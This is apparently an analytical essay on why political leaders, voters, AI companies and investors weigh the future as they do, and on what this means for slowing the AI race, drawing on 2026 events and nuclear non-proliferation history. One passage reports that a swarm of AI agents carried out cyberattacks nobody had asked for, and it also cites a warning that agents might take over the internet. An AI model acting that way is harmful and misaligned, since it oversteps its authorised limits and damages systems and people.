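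Relief and preparedness differ in many ways besides timing, but Jacobs and Matthews isolated timing in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) with an experiment in a national survey of Americans. Everyone read about a reform to Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid a funding crisis later. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, others in forty. Support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away, they report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013).

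The delay mattered mainly because people doubted that they would ever see the benefit. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), an early version of the study, found no detectable discount for the longer wait among people who trusted the government to use resources wisely. Those with little trust were highly sensitive to it. Telling people that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out also shrank the effect. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay for long-term investments if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. But at least one later experiment found that trust made no difference to how much timing mattered, so this explanation is not settled.

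If this is right, much of voters' apparent impatience is distrust, and the commitment problem exists within countries as well as between rivals. A government that asked its citizens to accept slower AI now for a share of abundance later would have to convince them that later governments would deliver that share. Making the share hard to cancel would help more than delivering it sooner. The experiment may understate the difficulty, because Social Security already pays out every month, whereas nobody has yet received a share of a thousandfold expansion.

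### Leaders who expect to stay longer

The cleanest evidence that term length itself changes politicians' behaviour comes from Argentina, where lotteries decided how long some legislators would serve. When the country returned to democracy in 1983, it elected its whole lower house at once and then drew lots to decide which of the 254 members would serve two years and which four. A similar lottery in 2001 gave senators terms of two, four or six years. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi compared how hard the legislators worked during their first two years. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises their results in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*.

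Longer terms raised an index of effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the House and 0.46 in the Senate. House members with four-year terms introduced nearly twice as many bills that became law as those with two-year terms. Campaigning does not seem to explain the difference, because senators with six-year terms also outworked those with four-year terms during a period when neither group faced an election. The effect was larger in competitive seats, where a short term meant a short horizon, than in safe seats, where members could expect to stay whichever term the lottery gave them.

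Because the term lengths were assigned by lottery, the result can't be explained by more diligent politicians winning longer terms. But a bill that pays off within a few years is a small investment compared with giving up a lead in AI, so the lottery is better evidence that term length matters than of how much it would matter in a decision about AI.

Studies of dictators examine larger decisions but use weaker methods. *How time horizons of autocrats impact health expenditure* (Yan and Lin, 2020) estimated how long each authoritarian regime in 95 countries could expect to survive, based on its wealth, ethnic and religious divisions, armed conflicts and type of government. Between 1995 and 2010, a doubling of expected survival was associated with an increase in health spending of about 0.8% of GDP. In Chad, health spending fell to 3.9% of GDP in 2005, after civil war broke out, compared with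 6.7% in a weighted average of similar countries. But war also destroys clinics and drains budgets, so it could reduce health spending even if the ruler felt secure.

Using data on 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, Wright (2008) found in *To Invest or Insure?* that foreign aid did more good under dictators with longer time horizons. Wright argues that insecure rulers spend on repression, on buying off opponents, and on private wealth in case they fall. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators from 116 countries, found that growth was lower where age or political danger shortened a ruler's time horizon.

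This does not mean that dictators as a group plan further ahead than elected leaders. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, points out that democracies differ widely in how much they invest for the long term. The evidence also concerns domestic investment. A ruler who funds hospitals because they will benefit people in ten years might, by the same reasoning, build weapons against a rival who will be dangerous in ten years.

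### When a short horizon eases rivalry

In Fearon's model, patience makes a declining state more likely to attack. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein finds a similar pattern in the history of great powers, including the rise of Germany in the late nineteenth century. Leaders of an established power could try to stop a rising one while it is still weak, but they tend to put this off because they benefit from cooperating now, the threat is distant, and they are unsure what the other state will want once it is strong.

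A rising power often looks further ahead. Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a discussion of the book from an Indian policy institute, gives the example of China under Deng Xiaoping, which hid its capabilities and waited. America took the immediate gains from trade while China built up its strength, and China's economy grew to nine times its 2001 size. Edelstein argues in *The Persistence of Great Power Politics* that this combination of horizons let cooperation between the two countries flourish. Their economic ties also supported the growth that China turned into military power. Edelstein now sees a moderately high risk of limited war between them, though nuclear weapons still make a major war unlikely.

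So short horizons made the rivalry milder for decades and may have made it worse afterwards. The argument is weakened because nobody can observe a leader's horizon directly, and analysts can easily infer a short one from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that impatience always favours racing.

Whether looking further ahead makes leaders more cooperative depends on when the danger arrives. A leader might think that a rival with better AI could become a military threat within three years, and that most of the wealth from AI is at least ten years away. If this leader looks only one year ahead, selling the rival advanced chips is attractive, because a successor would have to deal with the danger. A leader who looks four years ahead sees the threat but not the wealth, and has the strongest reason to race. One who looks thirty years ahead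 considers both. Longer horizons could therefore make leaders less cooperative at first, and more cooperative only when the horizons are much longer. Faster AI progress has a similar effect, since it can bring the threat into a leader's current term while most of the abundance remains outside it.

### What American leaders said about winning in 2026

*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that a journalist in Ireland asked Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who, he said, were raising things that would not happen. He also argued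 that winning would help to deal with the risks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further five days earlier, at an event run by the right-wing news site Breitbart. He warned that America would have no day after tomorrow if China won, according to the Chinese news item *美财长急了* (roughly, "the US Treasury secretary is getting anxious"; Sina Finance, 2026). He said that once China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter, and even a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield could not protect the country. In June, he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

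Taken literally, these remarks do not show impatience. Bessent warns that losing the race would forfeit the future, which an impatient leader would care little about. Trump refuses to slow down, apparently in part because he does not believe in the danger and in part because he thinks the winner takes nearly everything.

The behaviour of Congress also suggests that horizons are only part of the explanation. Every member of the House of Representatives was due to face voters that November, but the two party leaders there reached different conclusions. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, wanted some guardrails, but not if they meant losing the lead over China, which he called a matter of national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted decisive action to slow development. However, an opposition leader also has more to gain from criticising the government's policy.

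Believing that losing the race would forfeit the future can strengthen a leader's case for a deal. Suppose an American leader thinks the country has an 80% chance of winning, and that the winner takes 90% of a thousandfold larger total. If the loser still gets the other 10%, then under log utility racing has an expected utility of 7.06 and an even split has a utility of 6.91, so the leader should race even if China is certain to keep its word. If losing instead leaves the country with a thousandth of its present resources, the expected utility of racing falls to 4.61, and the leader should accept the split if China is at least 83% likely to honour it. With a 95% chance of winning, China would have to be at least 99% likely to honour it.

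A leader who believes what Bessent said should therefore want a reliable deal more than a leader who thinks losing would be tolerable, unless victory looks almost certain. Because the obstacle to a deal is the small chance of ruin if China cheats, patience again makes no difference, and strong verification would help far more than greater abundance.

The remarks may also have had a more immediate purpose. The Sina Finance item cites a view that Bessent was answering domestic opposition to large data centres. Superville and Tang describe the centres as a major election-year issue, with voters in both parties worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Talk of national survival is useful to a leader who wants data centres built before the next election, whatever that leader believes about the distant future. The US response to a Chinese offer of strict mutual inspection would reveal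 more about its motives than another speech. A government that mainly feared losing would have much more reason to explore the offer than one that mainly wanted investment and growth now.

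## How far ahead AI firms and their investors look

Most heads of listed companies answer to investors every quarter. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives about earnings targets. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and 55% said they would delay a new project to do so, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The executives were describing hypothetical choices and small sacrifices, so the survey is better evidence that they favor short-term earnings than of how much long-term value they would give up.

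In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used cancer trials to study how companies invest in research. A company usually has to show that its drug keeps patients alive longer, which takes more time when the patients would have lived for years anyway. One trial in advanced prostate cancer followed its patients for a median of 12.8 months, while one in early prostate cancer needed 9.1 years. Across types and stages of cancer, they found less private research where trials take longer. The pattern was much weaker in blood cancers, where regulators often accept earlier signs that a drug works. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

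Patent terms are another possible cause, besides impatience. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a long trial uses up years in which the company could have sold the drug without competition. Even a perfectly patient company might avoid a drug whose patent will expire soon after approval. Some of what looks like neglect of the future may therefore happen because the company would not own the later benefits.

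### Patience about profits a firm will own

AI companies look like a counterexample to corporate short-sightedness. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (reports cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That is about 28 times its annualised revenue at the end of November, which was about $50 billion (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). If the new investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends, OpenAI would have to be worth about $3.6 trillion in ten years.

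The spending extends well beyond one company. Axios (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that business investment driven by the AI build-out helped raise the official estimate of American growth.

This contradicts the survey less than it seems to. The surveyed executives feared missing an earnings target, but investors in AI companies have mostly not asked for earnings yet. These investors want growth and better models, so an AI executive who worries about the next quarter has a reason to go faster.

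Share markets also let impatient people invest in distant profits. An investor who expects OpenAI to make large profits in 2036 can sell the shares next year if other people still expect those profits. Investors have no similar market for a general promise to divide abundance or for a lower risk of catastrophe.

Firms may be patient about their own future profits and still give little weight to gains they would share with competitors. Suppose that slowing down would make the AI industry worth $100 billion more in ten years, split equally among three companies. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the gain is worth $61 billion today to the industry but only $20 billion to each company. A company would therefore refuse to bear a $30 billion cost alone. An outsider who compared only the $100 billion gain with the $30 billion cost might conclude that the company discounts the future at 13% a year,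 when its actual rate is 5%.

The example also leaves out everyone who does not own shares in an AI company. Most of the gains from abundance might go to customers and patients, and the companies would receive only what they could charge for. Even if they looked further ahead, the companies would not count the gains that went to others.

Heavy spending could also simply reflect investors' optimism about profits only a few years away. The losses are good evidence that AI firms can wait for profits they expect to keep, but weaker evidence that anyone involved is planning for 2050.

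### How falling behind can ruin a firm within months

Even a firm that is willing to wait for profits may need them now to keep up with its rivals. Suppose the company with the best model charges $2 for work that costs it $1 in computing. A rival whose model is a few months behind might be able to charge only 90 cents for the same work, at the same computing cost. The leader can spend its 50% margin on its next model, while the rival loses 10 cents on every sale before paying its researchers. Many customers will not switch to the better model that quickly, but the gap in margins can still turn a small technical lead into a larger one.

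A company that loses money also depends on investors continuing to believe in it. OpenAI's third-quarter loss was about $3.6 billion a month, so $30 billion would cover a little over eight months. If revenue fell by a fifth and costs stayed the same, it would cover seven. These figures are rough, since adjusted losses leave out some costs and OpenAI presumably has other money. But a company in this position could not slow down for a year unless its investors agreed first.

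Planned share offerings add to the pressure, because the price a company gets depends partly on how it compares with its rivals that month. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking offerings. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to a photo caption in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026).

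By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman apparently shares the worry behind the 2005 survey, that public investors make a company look less far ahead. But private investors also compare AI companies with one another, and OpenAI was still asking them for money.

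Racing helps a company survive, which is the kind of early benefit the timing objection requires. If slowing down adds a 20% risk of going under, a company's share of later profits has to be worth a quarter more to make up for it. But under a deal to share abundance, a leading company would normally get a smaller share.

### What the companies did in the autumn of 2026

If AI companies want everyone to slow down but fear doing so alone, one would expect them to ask for a common rule and mostly keep going until they get one. Events between September and December 2026 fit that prediction fairly well.

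On 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He warned that AI agents might take over the internet, drawing on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time well.

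Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", and that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then endorsed it too. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the calls would look like a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season tactic.

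This was a reasonable challenge, because a company can endorse a slowdown while giving up almost nothing. Altman partly accepted it. ABC News reports that he said publicly that OpenAI did not need legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, and that he promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence does not slow the company down.

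Amodei warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", whereas a company that slows down alone has no protection against losing that advantage.

### The White House Accord

The common commitment that followed did not include a speed limit. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

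- controls inside each company on what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, but it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu.

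These controls could make AI safer, but each costs money. Every signatory takes on similar costs, so none falls behind in the race by complying. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the labs because it does not change the reward for arriving first. On the day of the signing, OpenAI also announced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

### What Anthropic did alone

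Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and let the government hold back a model whose safety has not kept up with its abilities. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to help build later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.

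Anthropic also acted on its own, postponing the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the models' weights from theft and to improve alignment, writes Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had forced the decision. The company also adopted its own waiting period, of 14 days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards.

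These steps can weaken a company's competitive position. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a delay that long could use up half its lead.

Their effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. The delay is short because the danger depends on the whole research effort, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The two judgments are compatible because customers care about when a better product comes out.

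For the waiting periods, Lifland estimated the delay to the automation of AI research and of white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, did the same for superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
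|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that the waiting period applies throughout the rapid advance of AI, and Lifland's estimates are very uncertain. Still, a 60-day wait would apparently provide about a third of the year that Amodei gave as the lower end of what he wanted.

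In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days close to worthless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

Amodei would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if every company had to observe it, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period. Fear of losing ground to rivals explains this difference more easily than impatience does, because waiting 60 days postpones Anthropic's profits by about as much whether or not its rivals wait too. But Anthropic calls its own waiting period an experiment that it may extend, so it may be willing to wait longer than 14 days alone.

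Investors do not seem to have reacted badly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters, cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay too small to matter or expected strict rules to favour established companies. But the rise counts against the idea that any restraint frightens them.

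Caution can also have early benefits. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. This is Amodei's own account, and the effect seems most likely for practices that leave a company near the front of the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes does not.

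Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Restraint may well be easier once a company has raised money from its share offering, although Anthropic might have decided on the delay earlier.

Abundance played little part in the case for slowing down. Amodei's reasons were the risks of accidents and loss of control, and he mentions abundance mainly as a reason to build AI. In November, he argued against stopping or pausing, partly because of AI's great benefits and partly because of the danger of letting authoritarian states develop it first.

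### Whether investors expect abundance

Investors may give abundance little weight because they do not expect it, but share prices cannot show whether they expect it. With log utility, a fixed share of future output is worth the same today however large that output becomes, because each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. World output is about $120 trillion a year. At a 5% discount rate, OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation is what an investor would pay for about 0.1% of that output every year, forever, starting in ten years. The investor would pay the same whether the world economy stands still or grows a thousandfold. High valuations show that investors expect AI companies to own something valuable, which is a much weaker belief than expecting abundance.

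Interest rates are a better test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024) explain why in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. Log utility means that γ is 1. If everyone were sure of 30% growth a year and had an impatience of 1%, the real rate would be about 31%.

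A high probability of extinction would also raise rates, since savings are useless to people who do not expect to live to spend them. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors do not expect either outcome soon. Chow and colleagues find, using data from inflation-linked bonds in many countries, that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. But those forecasts differ by only a few percentage points, far less than a jump to 30% growth.

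Moderate interest rates are compatible with some belief in abundance. Suppose investors with log utility think there is a 10% chance that everyone will be a thousand times richer in 20 years, and otherwise expect growth of 2% a year. That chance adds only about half a percentage point to the 20-year real rate, while a 25% chance adds 1.4 points and a 50% chance adds 3.5. So investors could easily see a one-in-ten chance of abundance without a noticeable effect on bond yields, but a widespread belief that abundance was more likely than not should raise yields noticeably.

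*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect abundance more strongly. The fall was clearest at long maturities and also appeared in inflation-linked and corporate bonds.

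In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. A release moves prices only if it surprises people, so investors who had expected a better AI model could lower their forecasts even after a good one. The study also covers few releases, and other news affects bonds. It ends before the acceleration of 2026, when investors may have changed their minds.

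Low interest rates could also mean that investors expect abundance but not a share of it. Someone who expects AI companies to become immensely rich while their own income stays flat has no reason to save less. Low rates would then reflect distrust about how the gains will be divided. Either way, the people financing the race do not behave as if they expect to be a thousand times richer soon.

Stronger belief might not make anyone more restrained. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces human workers and their income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of control depends on its wealth when the AI is invented, so households that expect this compete to be richer than others by then. They accept low productive returns on capital because owning it also gives them a larger claim on future income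 from AI. When the model sets these claims in proportion to wealth and uses current forecasts of AI timelines, the one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%.

American one-year interest rates are nowhere near that level, so this competition has not taken hold across the economy. Something like it may be happening among AI companies, which accept huge losses now for a larger claim on later profits. In Maresca's model, the rate stays at about 3% if people don't compete for claims, even though the same abundance is coming. People compete because how the abundance will be divided is not yet settled, and being richer when it arrives will get them a larger share.

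## Nuclear energy offered in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons

In 1946, atomic energy, like AI now, looked like a source of both a decisive weapon and great wealth. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes an American government report from that year concluding that atomic weapons needed the same industry and technology that people were counting on to raise their standard of living. Over the next two decades, the United States made or helped to draft three offers that linked peaceful uses of atomic energy to restraint on weapons.

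| Offer | What countries without the bomb would give up | What they would receive | What countries with the bomb would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | National control of uranium and of any dangerous nuclear plant, starting early | Research, isotopes and some electricity, under licence from an international authority | Their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them, once controls and punishments were working |
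| Atoms for Peace (1953) | Nothing that the speech specified | Nuclear material and expert help for electricity, medicine and farming, once an agency could supply them | Some uranium and fissionable material, starting at once in small amounts |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, on joining, with inspections within about two years | Access to peaceful nuclear technology, with no fixed amount or date | Nothing by a fixed date, though they had to negotiate towards disarmament |

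### Who would go first in 1946

Only the United States had the bomb when its delegate Bernard Baruch addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that might threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Under its licences, countries could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and "to some extent" produce power.

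The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how, but only after a control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. No country could veto those punishments. Other countries would have to act sooner. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to locate the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while America still had its bombs. Baruch promised that the United States, too, would give up national control in stages, but he gave no dates.

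Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and controls would follow. Either order left one side exposed, since Baruch's required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme relying on an American promise, and Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch argued that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", and Stalin could have made the same argument about giving up the chance to build one.

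The two sides never agreed on the order of the steps, and the plan failed. A better order might not have saved it. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

The benefits were also a long way off. Two of the US government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted during the war that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after Baruch's speech, and started up the first reactor to supply an electricity grid in 1954, five years after the bomb test. It got both without any international authority. An offer to share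 a technology is a weak reason for restraint if the other side expects to develop it anyway.

Some writers now propose a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect it to meet some of the same obstacles. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which would make inspection harder than under the Baruch Plan.

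### Small contributions instead of full control

By December 1953 the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union also had the bomb. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed to the UN that governments with nuclear stockpiles "begin now" to contribute uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and use it in medicine, in farming and, above all, to generate electricity for places that lacked it.

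Each side would contribute a little, so a country that gave its share and saw its rival hold back would have lost almost nothing. This avoided the argument about who should go first. Eisenhower said a great virtue of the proposal was that it could start without a worldwide system of inspection, which had caused much suspicion.

The contributions were also too small to restrain anyone. A government could have given the agency 100 kilograms of material and made another tonne for bombs in the same year. Eisenhower hoped that contributions would begin to reduce the destructive power of the stockpiles, but both sides went on building. His proposals for détente came to nothing, as Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* recounts, although the UN unanimously approved the agency in October 1956. It began work the next year as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

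Atoms for Peace, to which Amodei has compared an offer to share AI's benefits, became mainly a way to spread nuclear technology and did much less for disarmament. Eisenhower told the UN that the capability for peaceful nuclear power "is here today", months before any reactor supplied a grid. American officials were soon citing cooperation agreements with 39 countries, according to a US statement in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The speech had not asked those countries to give up anything, but the United States attached promises of peaceful use to the individual agreements.

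### What the 1968 treaty exchanged

The fullest version of the bargain is in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and agreed not to pass them on. All other members agreed not to make or acquire any, and to accept IAEA inspections of their peaceful nuclear work. Three articles set out what they would get in return:

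- Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, and those able to help others are to do so.
- Article V offers members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The price is to be as low as possible, with no charge for research and development.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

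Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons had to keep their side of the bargain first. Their obligation began when they joined, and inspectors could check it. Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline for results, so nobody could say when they would be in breach. Article IV also doesn't specify how much help with nuclear energy countries would get.

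The members without nuclear weapons did have some protection. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so its promise to forgo nuclear weapons is not permanent. The treaty also came up for renewal after 25 years, and members could have let it lapse then if the nuclear powers had not done enough. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

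The treaty also gave countries without nuclear weapons an early benefit. If two rivals joined together, each immediately got the other's promise not to build a bomb, and inspections followed soon afterwards. For a country worried about its neighbours, that could be worth more than a reactor in ten years' time, and it didn't depend on forecasts about nuclear energy.

### A benefit that never arrived

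Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas. The drafters of Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took this seriously enough to include rules for pricing the explosions. The technology never proved useful, so the nuclear-armed states had almost no benefits to share.

The bargain survived even though the benefits failed to appear. The nuclear powers had promised to share "potential benefits", so they had not broken their promise, and members had other reasons to stay. A promise to share AI abundance could end the same way. If the abundance never came, the countries that had made the promise would owe nothing, while those that had held back in return might already have fallen behind. Whether they kept holding back would depend on what else they were getting from the agreement.

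Nuclear electricity was a much larger part of the offer than peaceful explosions, but it reached relatively few countries. Miller counted 31 with operating nuclear energy programmes in 2017, while the treaty has about 190 members. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power between 1945 and 2003 and never began building a power reactor. Almost no members have left the treaty, which suggests that most did not join for the electricity, because otherwise many would have felt cheated and left. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since many members could not have built a bomb anyway and so gave up little by staying.

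### How a peaceful reactor helped India

India never joined the treaty. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, India received a research reactor called CIRUS from Canada in the 1950s under Atoms for Peace, and heavy water to run it from the United States. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test, in 1974. It called the device a peaceful nuclear explosive, the same label used for the technology that Article V had offered to share.

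Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its programme before receiving the benefits, whereas India received the benefits first and was supposed to show restraint afterwards. Providing the benefits first moved the risk from the recipient to the suppliers, who could only refuse to supply more because they could not take back a working reactor or the training that came with it.

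Exporting countries tightened their rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the new rules also affected other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, in direct response to the test, and halted its nuclear exports to India a few years later. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and the rest of the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

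India tested again in 1998, yet in 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he would work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with it. A government watching this might have concluded that building a bomb would delay the benefits by about three decades but not forfeit them. For a leader who expected to be in office for ten years, though, that delay would be little different from losing the benefits altogether.

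### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

To find out whether India was an exception, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

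Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the help the IAEA gave countries between 1972 and 2000. They counted each country's projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as prospecting for uranium or designing reactors. They then estimated the country's chance of having a weapons programme the following year, accounting for its military disputes, rivals, alliances, trade and treaty membership. An increase from the average of 0.7 projects to 4.1 was associated with a rise in that chance from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the rise was 12 percentage points.

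A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with uranium, so its weapons plans may explain the projects. Brown and Kaplow tested this by looking at timing, and found some sign that fuel-cycle projects increased up to three years before a weapons programme began, although the evidence for an increase that early is weak. A government could also have been considering a bomb for more than three years before officially starting work on one.

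Miller asked a narrower question, about power reactors and not nuclear help in general. The answer depends on which reactors count:

| Countries compared, 1954 to 2000 | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |
| Reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
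| No reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |

The last column follows from Miller's percentages and the number of yearly observations behind them, and it shows how little evidence there is. One of the four programmes in the first row is Iran's, which began while the war with Iraq had halted work on the country's power reactor.

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After accounting for this, Miller finds that a reactor operating or under construction is associated with about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference well within the range of chance. A substantial industrial base multiplies the odds by about seven. Miller ran nine versions of the analysis with different measures of nuclear energy and different controls. Reactors were associated with lower odds in seven, but none showed a clear effect in either direction.

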